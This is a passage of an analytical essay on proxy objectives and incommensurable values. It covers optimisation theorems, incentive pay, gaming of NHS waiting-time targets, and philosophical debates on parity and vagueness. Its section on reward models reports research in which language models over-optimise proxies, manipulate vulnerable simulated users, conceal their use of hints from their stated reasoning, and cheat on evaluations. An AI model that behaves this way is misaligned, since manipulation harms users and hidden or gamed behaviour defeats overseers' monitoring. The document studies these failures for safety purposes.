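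The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. This can't work if the robot is free to do anything that raises the proxy, because it might give up a vast amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain. In that case, the safest thing to do is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, in the sense that it reduces unmentioned attributes only to free resources for mentioned ones. They then define the sensitivity of each attribute:

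sensitivity = (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

This is roughly the true utility gained per unit of resources when attribute s increases slightly. They prove that if the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes, raising the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

In the budget example, the sensitivity of health is 1/(2√h). At h = 20, the sensitivities are about 0.11 for health and 0.06 for independence, so health is the right proxy. At h = 50, they are equal and the authority should stop. At h = 80, the values are reversed, so the authority should maximise independence.

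This remedy needs a limit on the robot's speed, because people have to revise the proxy before the world has changed too much. It may also stop short of the best state, because the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies. At each stage, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and all other attributes stay fixed. This process converges on the best feasible state if utility and the resource limit have suitable curvature.

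Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the information all of this requires. Different attributes matter most at different times, so the authority would have to be able to measure every one of them and know how much each contributes to true utility. An authority that knew all this could maximise true utility directly.

Neth more modestly suggests pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. This requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because effects may be delayed, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the planner is helping. An AI planner must also let people switch it off. Neth still finds the approach plausible for public policy, though a public body may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target.

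### Harm without one true utility function

The figures 13.4, 14.1 and 10 all come from the formula √h + √i, which contains an exchange rate between health and independence. If the two goods are incommensurable, no formula of this kind is correct.

The first theorem still holds in full, because its proof uses the proxy and the resource limit but not true utility. An authority that maximises h will therefore spend nothing on independence, whether or not anyone can determine what independence is worth.

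The turning point at h = 50 depends on giving health and independence equal weight. If independence gets twice the weight, so that U = √h + 2√i, the best split is h = 20, and moving any money to health does harm from the start. Giving health twice the weight instead makes the best split h = 80. If both weightings are reasonable, there is no fact about whether moving money from h = 20 to h = 50 was an improvement.

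The second theorem also depends on having a utility function, and it needs more than a ranking. Neth shows that compactness still holds if one changes the zero or the unit of utility. It may fail if one replaces the function with another that ranks every state in the same order. Neth proposes two alternative conditions that require less:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that is best overall, at least one unmentioned good is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
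- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned good is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state that reduces it to its lower bound is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

Neth points out that Minimal Balance assumes less about utility, because it depends only on which states are best. But if goods are incommensurable, there may be no best state, only many states that no other state is better than. Spending everything on health could lead to one of these, and Minimal Balance would then give no reason to reject that option.

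Actual Balance is more useful here because it requires only a ranking, and Neth notes that the ranking need not be complete. A person might be unable to compare h = 40 with h = 60 and still be sure that the present arrangement is better than any in which nobody gets help to live independently. That judgement is enough to show that maximising h would do harm, though not at what point the harm begins.

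An authority could also describe harm by setting a floor, a minimum level of a good that every plan must reach. If independence must receive at least 30 units, any plan that spends more than 70 units on health is unacceptable, and nobody has to decide how much health would make up for the lost independence.

Dominance is another test, but it catches fewer cases. A dominated plan is clearly a bad choice, but no plan dominates spending all 100 units on health, because every other split provides less health. The test does catch waste, such as a plan that gains 100 life-years and keeps 10 people at home when another gains as many life-years and keeps 25 at home. A planner that counts only life-years treats these two plans as tied and may return the worse one.

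### Whether the assumptions fit real plans

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute is desirable and uses resources. This nearly guarantees a conflict between the goods in the proxy and the goods outside it. In practice, however, some changes improve several goods at once, and some situations are bad for everyone and also waste money.

The assumption is more reasonable for an authority with a fixed budget. It may at first be able to improve both health and independence by cutting waste. After that, more spending on one means less on the other, and a planner that keeps maximising its score will reach that point. The result is therefore best read as describing what happens once the resources run out, and someone has to check whether they have.

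A more serious objection is that planners choose actions, and one action usually affects many goods. Say that every £1,000 spent on handrails adds 2 points to health, by preventing falls, and 2 points to independence. If handrails are the only option, a planner that maximises health will also maximise independence. The goods are separate in principle, but the planner has no way to trade one for the other.

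This makes a proxy safer only while the options stay the same. If the authority can also buy places in a nursing home, which add 3 points to health and take 1 from independence for every £1,000, the planner will buy those instead. With £10,000 to spend, health goes up by 30 points instead of 20, while independence falls by 10 instead of rising by 20. A more capable planner is likely to find more options of this kind, so a proxy that was good enough for a weak planner may be unsafe for a strong one. But more capable AI systems may also get better at learning what people care about, and we can't tell from this model whether that ability will improve faster than the ability to find harmful options.

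The theorem also covers only some kinds of proxy. Neth notes that a proxy might include every good but combine them wrongly. If the authority maximised 3√h + √i when true utility was √h + √i, it would choose h = 90, and true utility would fall from its starting value of 13.4 to 12.6.

A proxy might be something that nobody values for itself, such as the number of steps people walk each day. Neth points out that the first theorem still applies, because it requires only that the proxy rises with the attributes it measures, and health is then one of the unmeasured attributes. People who walk more may well be healthier now, but a planner that maximised steps would sacrifice health wherever doing so increased the number of steps.

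The theorem describes the long run but doesn't specify how long that is. Whether real organisations optimise far enough to do damage is an empirical question.

### Teachers, builders and measured tasks

Economists studied a similar problem in people's jobs long before this. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents thought teachers would drop activities that the tests didn't cover, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

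The opponents can draw a good argument from the paper's model. In it, a worker divides their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured task encourages effort on it, but it also means the worker gives up more pay by spending time on anything else. Prendergast (1999) describes the result as a shift in activity from tasks that don't earn pay to those that do.

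For a worker who isn't worried about risk, with one measured task and one unmeasured task, the formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task comes down to:

rate = B1 − d × B2

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B2 is the same for the unmeasured task. d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth £10, an hour of discussion is worth £16, and each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of discussion. The best rate of pay for preparation is then £10 − (0.5 × £16) = £2 an hour. If each hour of preparation displaces a full hour of discussion, the formula gives −£6. Workers can usually reduce their measured output freely, so charging them for it would achieve little, and the best practical rate may be zero. If the tasks support each other, d is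 negative and the employer should pay more than £10 an hour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best for a builder renovating someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the owner if the builder neglects these entirely. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing quickly. The result assumes that the builder will willingly do some work without a bonus, and that effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to.

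An AI planner doesn't get tired or need bonuses, but with a fixed budget it faces the same kind of choice as a worker with a fixed amount of attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, the care authority could set aside money for independence that the planner in charge of the health budget couldn't use, though someone would still have to decide how much.

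### Waiting times in the English health service

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the best-documented large case. From 2001, the government published a yearly star rating for every organisation in England's National Health Service. Each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target in a single score that emphasised a few key ones, including waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public criticism and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, which allows a rough comparison.

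The reported improvements were large:

- In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did.
- Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After this became a key target for their ratings, the worst service managed nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03.
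- By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned admission to hospital. The figures were 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the approach worked by focusing managers' efforts on waiting times. The comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom supports him, and so do the ambulance figures. The 75% target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only after the target began to affect the ratings.

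But much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three.

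Some hospitals met their targets by making other patients wait. Patients sat in ambulances outside emergency departments until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

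The eye clinic closely fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. New patients saw a doctor sooner, and their appointments came from patients whom the target didn't count. The shorter waits were a real benefit, so the earlier policy did not dominate the new one. The new policy is still easy to condemn without an exchange rate, because a minimum standard of follow-up care would have ruled it out. The altered ambulance records are a different problem because changing a number helps nobody. An ambulance service that did this while neglecting something else would be worse for patients in every respect that had changed.

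Bevan and Hood compare the system to Soviet planning, where managers also had strong reasons to meet their targets and planners had trouble measuring quality. Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible manager would exceed the plan only slightly. A target with a threshold causes a similar problem because it gives people already above the threshold no reason to do better. English ambulance services tended to meet the 75% target without exceeding it.

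The evidence doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, or how far damage to unmeasured care offset it. They found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, depending on the study, but the studies were too patchy to give a reliable total. They also note that the obvious alternatives to targets have problems too. The health service had long waits for 40 years before the targets were introduced.

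### Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers of language models often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and it can be wrong about unusual answers.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Neth notes that these curves resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

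One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. For this method, they found that the change in the gold score roughly followed the formula:

gain = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models with more training data did better, but the gain still rose and then fell. The experiment didn't directly measure human welfare, because the gold standard was itself a model.

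Later work has looked for ways to avoid over-optimising a proxy. One approach is to use several reward models and look for answers that score well on all of them. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but Neth points out that it can't protect a good that none of them measures. A proxy may also track the true reward well under existing behaviour but stop doing so when a system optimises it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) addresses this by penalising the system for moving too far from the situations that existing behaviour leads to. Like holding unmentioned attributes fixed, this gives up some possible improvements for safety.

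People's approval can also be a poor proxy for their welfare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Harm to so few users would barely lower an average satisfaction score, and in this case the harmed users gave good ratings anyway.

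Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints in the questions pointed to. The models learned to use the hints almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

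A language model may also fail to balance several goods even when its instructions mention all of them. Pihlakas and colleagues (2025), in *Notable Runaway-Optimiser-Like LLM Failure Modes*, gave language models simple tasks with many steps. In some, the model had to keep several quantities close to their targets, where too much was as bad as too little. In another, it had to divide its efforts between goods with diminishing returns, much like the authority dividing money between h and i. The models often did well at first, then began to maximise one quantity and neglect the others, and they usually didn't recover. They succeeded to the end in some runs, so they seem to have understood the task. The objective included every good, so an incomplete proxy can't explain the failures. The tests used simplified text descriptions and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

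## Why some goods may not fit in one function

If a designer added the missing goods to a planner's objective, sacrificing them would count against its score. But the designer would then need a formula that combines all the goods, and there may be no correct one. People who think there is none may be relying on any of three claims: that goods are plural, that they have no common measure, or that some options are incomparable.

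### Plural goods, common measures and comparable plans

Goods are plural if they don't all reduce to amounts of one thing, such as pleasure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of a painting's beauty, which would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful just meant pleasing viewers. Most philosophers find it implausible that all values reduce to one.

Different goods could still have a common measure. Suppose keeping one person at home were always worth exactly two life-years. Independence and health would still be different goods, but the care authority's planner could count each person kept at home as 2 and each life-year as 1, and its scores would be correct.

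Goods without a common measure can still be comparable. The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is clearly longer. Similarly, Chang points out that someone could rank values by importance without a unit for how much more important one is than another. A person might hold that even the smallest gain in liberty outranks any gain in comfort. This ranking settles every conflict between the two goods, though no amount of comfort is worth a unit of liberty.

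In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, Chang therefore suggests that cost-benefit analysis and maximisation may be able to do without precise units, but not without comparability. This seems right for a planner that knows what each plan will do, since it only has to find the top-ranked plan. A planner facing uncertainty needs more than a ranking, so the lack of a common unit is a problem for it even if every pair of outcomes is comparable.

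Two options can be incomparable only with respect to something specific. Plans A and C are comparable in cost, since they cost the same, but may be incomparable in how much they do for residents' welfare. Specifying the respect often removes the difficulty. For example, apples and oranges are proverbially impossible to compare, but oranges are better for preventing scurvy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) defend the same point in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, which discusses what hard comparisons mean for robots.

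Options can therefore be comparable even when they involve plural goods. Suppose plan A gains 100 life-years and keeps 10 people at home, while plan B gains 1 life-year and keeps 11 people at home. Neither plan dominates, but most people would call A better without needing an exchange rate. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, denies that values can be both incommensurable and comparable. Easy comparisons like this one seem to count against his view, though he warns that counterexamples alone can't defeat a conceptual argument.

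### The small-improvement argument

Anyone who thinks that plans A and C are incomparable needs a separate argument, and the usual one uses a slightly better version of one option, such as A+, which gains one more life-year than A. The argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C, so A+ would be better than C. Step 3 denies this, so A and C are not equally good.
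5. A is therefore not better than C, not worse than C and not equal to C.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, but it wouldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Herlitz's argument about curing headaches and saving a life has the same structure.

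The argument requires only that some improvement to A is too small to make it better than C. Anyone who denies this has to accept that an extra minute of life could make A better than C. A much larger improvement could still matter, and a version of A that gained 10,000 life-years might well be better than C.

Step 2 holds because A+ dominates A. Steps 1 and 3 are open to doubt because they rest on people's judgement that neither plan is better, and someone might fail to see that A+ is better than C even if it is. Philosophers have given four main explanations of cases like this.

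### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz accepts the conclusion, and he also thinks that some goods depend on people treating them as incomparable with others. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

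Chang replies that the relation between friendship and money looks asymmetric, while incomparability is symmetric (if A is incomparable with C, then C is incomparable with A). People who wouldn't sell a friendship would gladly buy one if they could, which suggests that they rank friendship above money, at least up to some very large sum.

Chang thinks A and C are comparable but "on a par". In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that this is a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of gradually worse sculptors, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

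The same argument works for the care authority. Suppose we take life-years away from A one at a time until it gains only 10. C dominates this reduced plan, because it also gains 10 life-years and keeps 100 people at home instead of 10, so the two are comparable. We then put the life-years back one at a time. Chang holds that between two very different things, such a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. After 90 steps the plan is A again, so A must be comparable with C. By the small-improvement argument, A isn't better than C, worse than C or equal to it, so they must be comparable in a fourth way.

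Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle about the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang has argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson rejects this defence. The objection seems serious, because a vague word would be likely to mislead us over a series of 90 small steps.

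John Broome thinks that vagueness explains the original cases too. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (2009), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks there is no determinate answer. We can hold plan C fixed and order versions of plan A by the number of life-years they gain. The versions at the bottom are worse than C, and those at the top are better. If exactly one version lies in between, it is equal to C. If there are several, either it is false that any of them is better or worse than C, or it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. The second possibility is vagueness, and Broome argues that it holds in every such case.

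His original argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that C is better than A, and not false that A is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose there were a zone where it was false that either plan was better, and the zone's upper edge were vague. Within that vague edge, it would be false that C was better, and neither true nor false that the version of A was better. The principle then implies that the version of A is better, so the edge is not vague after all. Such a zone would need perfectly sharp edges, and it is hard to believe that one particular life-year marks the edge.

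The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle. The vagueness view doesn't depend on that principle, and Elson defends the view without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Broome has since given other arguments. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he describes two of them as inconclusive and adds one about how "better than" guides choice. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out real gaps in the ranking and describes a model that allows both vagueness and gaps. Broome also insists that a vague zone can be wide and that choices within it can matter a great deal.

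The last explanation is that people don't know which plan is better. Donald Regan holds that if we describe any two things in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. On this view, A+ may be better than C even though nobody can tell, so steps 1 and 3 of the argument are unjustified.

More information doesn't always help. The care authority might know exactly who would live longer and who would stay at home under each plan, and still be unable to rank the plans. Regan could answer that the authority lacks knowledge about value, which facts about residents can't supply. No example can refute this, because whenever people know the facts and still can't rank the options, they could be ignorant about value. But this answer doesn't help a designer who has to set an exchange rate today.

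| Explanation | How A and C compare | What this means for an objective function |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better and they are not equal | No function gives the correct ranking |
| Parity (Chang) | They are comparable but on a par | No function gives the correct ranking, because numbers have no fourth relation |
| Vagueness (Broome) | It is neither true nor false that A is better | No function is determinately correct |
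| Ignorance (Regan) | One is better or they are exactly equal | A correct function may exist, but nobody knows which it is |

Philosophers haven't settled which explanation is right, and different ones may fit different cases. For someone writing an objective, the disagreement between Raz, Chang and Broome matters less than the disagreement all three have with Regan, because only Regan's view allows for a correct exchange rate that better thinking might discover.

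### What a function needs from a ranking

A function u represents a ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Such a function ranks every pair of plans, so it can represent only a complete ranking. If neither A nor C may score higher, then u(A) = u(C). A+ is better than A, so u(A+) > u(A) = u(C). This ranks A+ above C, but in the small-improvement argument A+ is not better than C. Rabinowicz notes that this rules out even an ordinal measure, in which the numbers give only each item's position in the ranking.

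A function can still preserve every comparison that holds while adding other rankings, as in the single-number approach that Herlitz considers. Adding life-years to people at home gives A+ a score of 111, A and C 110 each, B 100 and D 90. This correctly puts A+ above A and B above D, but it also adds rankings that put A+ above C and A above B. If life-years count double, A scores 210 and C scores 120. If people at home count double, those two scores are reversed. All three formulas satisfy dominance, so a designer can't use dominance to choose among them.

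Perhaps the mistake is to give each plan a single number. A planner could give it a range instead, and rank one plan above another only if its whole range is higher. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that ranges can't represent parity either, and supports this with a mathematical proof. A simple case shows the kind of difficulty that arises. Let C+ be a version of C that keeps 101 people at home. Suppose that A+ is better than A and C+ is better than C, but that neither improvement settles the comparison with the other plan. The ranges then have to satisfy:

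top of A < bottom of A+ ≤ top of C < bottom of C+

The outer inequalities hold because A+ is better than A and C+ is better than C. The middle one holds because A+ is not better than C. Together they place the whole range of C+ above the whole range of A, so the planner would rank C+ above A. This contradicts the assumption that improving C to C+ does not make it better than A. Ranges can leave some pairs unranked, but they cannot represent this ordinary pattern.

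### A complete ranking that no function represents

Even a complete ranking may not fit in one function. Suppose plans differ in years of life and hours of help at home, both measured on a continuous scale. An authority ranks plans by years of life and uses hours of help only to break ties. This is a lexical order, like the order of words in a dictionary. It is transitive and ranks every pair of plans, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent it.

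To see why, suppose there were such a function:

1. For every x, the plan (x, 1) is better than the plan (x, 0), so there is a gap between their scores.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction.
3. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because both plans with the larger x score higher than both plans with the smaller x.
4. Every x therefore has a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

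The lexical order is not continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change to a plan can make its position in the ranking jump. A plan with 10 years of life and no help at home ranks below one with 10 years and 100 hours of help. Adding one second of life to the first plan moves it above the second. Debreu also proved that any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of points on a plane has a function that represents it.

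Debreu's result is less of an obstacle in software, because a computer can store only finitely many values. If life-years come in whole numbers and the authority serves at most 1,000 people, the formula 1,001 × life-years + people at home reproduces the lexical order exactly. One extra life-year adds 1,001 points, more than keeping all 1,000 people at home could add. The result shows that being able to rank everything isn't the same as having a scale of value, but a planner can still follow a priority order.

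### Arrow's theorem with goods in place of voters

A designer without exchange rates might try to use only the order of the plans on each good. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how little this can achieve. Arrow proved it about voters, but the mathematics is the same if each voter's ranking of candidates becomes a ranking of plans by one good. Suppose there are at least three plans and a finite number of goods. No rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

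- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always produces a complete, transitive overall ranking.
- If one plan ranks above another on every good, it ranks above it overall.
- How two plans compare overall depends only on how those two plans rank on each good.
- No single good decides every comparison in which it ranks one plan above another.

Ranking plans by which one wins on most goods violates the first condition. Suppose the order from best to worst is P, Q, R on health, Q, R, P on independence, and R, P, Q on liberty. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each on two of the three goods, so the ranking is circular.

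Awarding points for a plan's rank on each good breaks the third condition. A ranks above C on health but below it on independence, so with one point for first place and none for second, they tie. Suppose we add a plan E that gains 50 life-years and keeps 5 people at home. A dominates E, so nobody should choose E. The order on health is now A, E, C, and the order on independence is C, A, E. With two points for first place and one for second, A scores 3 and C scores 2, so adding a plan that nobody should choose has made A the winner.

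The authority could avoid this problem by using more information than the rankings contain. If it knows how much more health and how much less independence A provides than C, and how those amounts compare, it can add them up and satisfy all the other conditions. This requires comparing a gain in one good with a loss in another, which the authority can't do just by measuring each good precisely. If the goods are incommensurable, there is no correct way to make that comparison in some cases.

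Multiplying the two measures gives the same ranking whether the authority counts life in years or days, but it still fixes an exchange rate, in percentages. Doubling the life-years always makes up for halving the number of people at home, and the authority would need a reason to accept that.

A planner can also avoid Arrow's result by giving up completeness and ranking one plan above another only when the first dominates the second. This meets the remaining conditions but leaves most pairs unranked. Another option is to let one good decide every conflict. Arrow's theorem shows that a planner can't get a satisfactory complete ranking of plans using only their rankings on each good. It doesn't prove that the goods are incommensurable, because it excludes all other information about them.

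### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) is the most direct attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from impossibility theorems. Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside because it depends partly on the incomparability of different people's preferences, which may not apply to AI systems. That reason is insufficient when the theorem is applied to goods, because incommensurability would limit comparisons between them in the same way.

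Eckersley relies instead on two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The first shows that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unattractive conclusions. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better one made up of far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Another is that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives. A third is that one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.

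The second theorem is simpler. Its Quality Condition states that some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Suppose this population is 1,000 people with a welfare of 100. The other three conditions then lead to a contradiction:

1. Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add a great many people with a welfare of 1. Adding lives worth living while improving everyone else's doesn't make things worse.
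2. Replace this population with an equal one of the same size, where everyone has a welfare of 2. If enough people joined in step 1, the equal population is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everyone gains and nobody is unequal.

The final population is therefore better than the original 1,000. But its members all have very low welfare, so the Quality Condition implies that the original population is at least as good.

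Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. Learning the objective from human judgements doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. He suggests replacing the objective function with either a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another.

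He also proves how much uncertainty each replacement needs. In a partial ranking, at least two of the steps in such a circle must be unranked. If only one were, the planner could infer the missing comparison from the other steps. If the planner uses probabilities instead, at least one condition in a circle of n steps must have at least a 1/n chance of being false. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions above, so their chances of failing must add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of failing.

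The conclusion about objective functions doesn't follow from the theorems alone. The contradiction in the second theorem uses transitivity but not completeness. Each condition requires a definite ranking, so a partial ranking can't meet all four either. Eckersley says that a partial ranking satisfies a condition "uncertainly" when it leaves the relevant pair unranked. One could equally say that it fails the condition without contradicting it. Preferring partial rankings requires the further assumption that leaving a pair unranked is less bad than ranking it the wrong way round. This is a judgement about risk, and quite a plausible one for a system that might act on the ranking.

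One could also give up a condition, as some philosophers do by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. This is a good reason for caution, but it would apply to any disputed moral question, with or without an impossibility theorem.

The theorems also barely apply to trade-offs between health and independence. They compare populations by a single good, welfare, which they assume people can measure and compare. The difficulties arise from how welfare is distributed across populations of different sizes. Eckersley expects similar results for conflicts between well-being, freedom, knowledge and other goods, but offers this as a conjecture. For a fixed group of residents, a function such as √h + √i, where h is health and i is independence, is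 complete, transitive and consistent with dominance. If the function is wrong, it is because nothing justifies its exchange rates, and logic alone can't establish that.

Eckersley's two replacements fit different views of the hard cases. Leaving a pair unranked suits someone who agrees with Raz, while assigning a probability that one option is better most naturally suits someone who agrees with Regan that there is a fact about which is better. Either way, the planner still has to do something when its objective doesn't settle the choice. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal.

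### Does every choice imply an exchange rate?

Many economists would reply that exchange rates between such goods are unavoidable. An authority that lets a frail person live alone accepts some risk of a fatal fall in return for independence, even if it claims never to trade life for other goods. When money is short, choosing C over A gives up 90 life-years so that 90 more people can stay at home. On this view, an authority that refuses to state a rate still uses one, but the people affected can't see what it is.

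This objection came up in a discussion of whether AI can handle incommensurable values. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post introducing his 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society*, McCay argues that incommensurability may limit which tasks AI can take over and make it harder to align AI with human values. One of his examples is legal work, which often sets justice against efficiency or rights against risk. He suggests building models that recognise such conflicts and testing how they deal with them. In a 2026 follow-up, *An incommensurability benchmark*, he asks what a good test would be. Such a test seems hard to mark, because its answer key can't use a correct exchange rate between the values.

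A reader replied to the first post that every action has some chance of trading one value for another. The reader argued that if the values were incommensurable, people would constantly face such conflicts and could never decide anything, so no one could act on incommensurability.

Hidden rates can cause the kind of waste Herlitz calls value leakage. Suppose the authority's northern office gives up 5 places at home to gain 1 life-year, and its southern office gives up 5 life-years to keep 1 person at home. If both had decided the other way, the authority would have had 4 more life-years and 4 more people at home. Stating a rate would have exposed the problem, but any rate that values a life-year at between one fifth of a place at home and five places would have prevented the waste. Consistency therefore gives the authority a reason to coordinate its choices, and perhaps to adopt some rate,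 but doesn't make any one rate in that range correct.

A rate inferred from a choice is also different from a rate that justifies the choice. Suppose the authority tosses a coin between A and C, and C wins. An observer could infer that the authority values a person at home at least as much as a life-year. The observer would infer the same rate if the authority had chosen C after a year of debate, or despite a nursing-home owner's attempt to bribe it to reject C. The inferred rate therefore can't be what makes the choice a good one. It is also only a minimum, since choosing C is consistent with valuing a person at home at one life-year or at twenty.

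Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that an economist who works out someone's utility function from a choice can't use it to explain the same choice without circularity. The explanation is useful only if it predicts what the person will do elsewhere, and Edmonds doubts that it generally does. Chess players, for example, weigh their number of pieces against control of the centre and the time left on the clock, but the balance changes with the position and the opponent. He concludes that the trade-off is a result of their decision-making and not the motive for it.

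This difference matters for a planner because it needs an exchange rate before it chooses, and it then applies that rate to every later case. The authority may have chosen C because many of the residents that year had families nearby. A planner that learned "one person at home is worth at least one life-year" from this choice would use a description of one decision as a reason for thousands of others, including decisions about residents with no family at all.

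The charge of paralysis depends on the assumption that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes this from a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative is better. By the weaker standard, the authority may choose either A or C if they are incomparable, but it must still reject D in favour of B. Chang doesn't think a choice between incomparable options would be justified, because she holds that justification always depends on how the options compare. This is part of why parity matters to her. Even on her view, the authority shouldn't respond to A and C by doing nothing if doing nothing is worse than both.

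The reader who replied to McCay also argued that if you think two values are probably incommensurable, but aren't certain, you should act as though they were commensurable. The argument is that you could have a reason to choose either option only if the values are commensurable.

The first premise is doubtful, because the authority has reasons for both plans even if the goods are incommensurable. Plan A saves lives and plan C keeps people at home, but the authority has no way to settle the conflict between those reasons.

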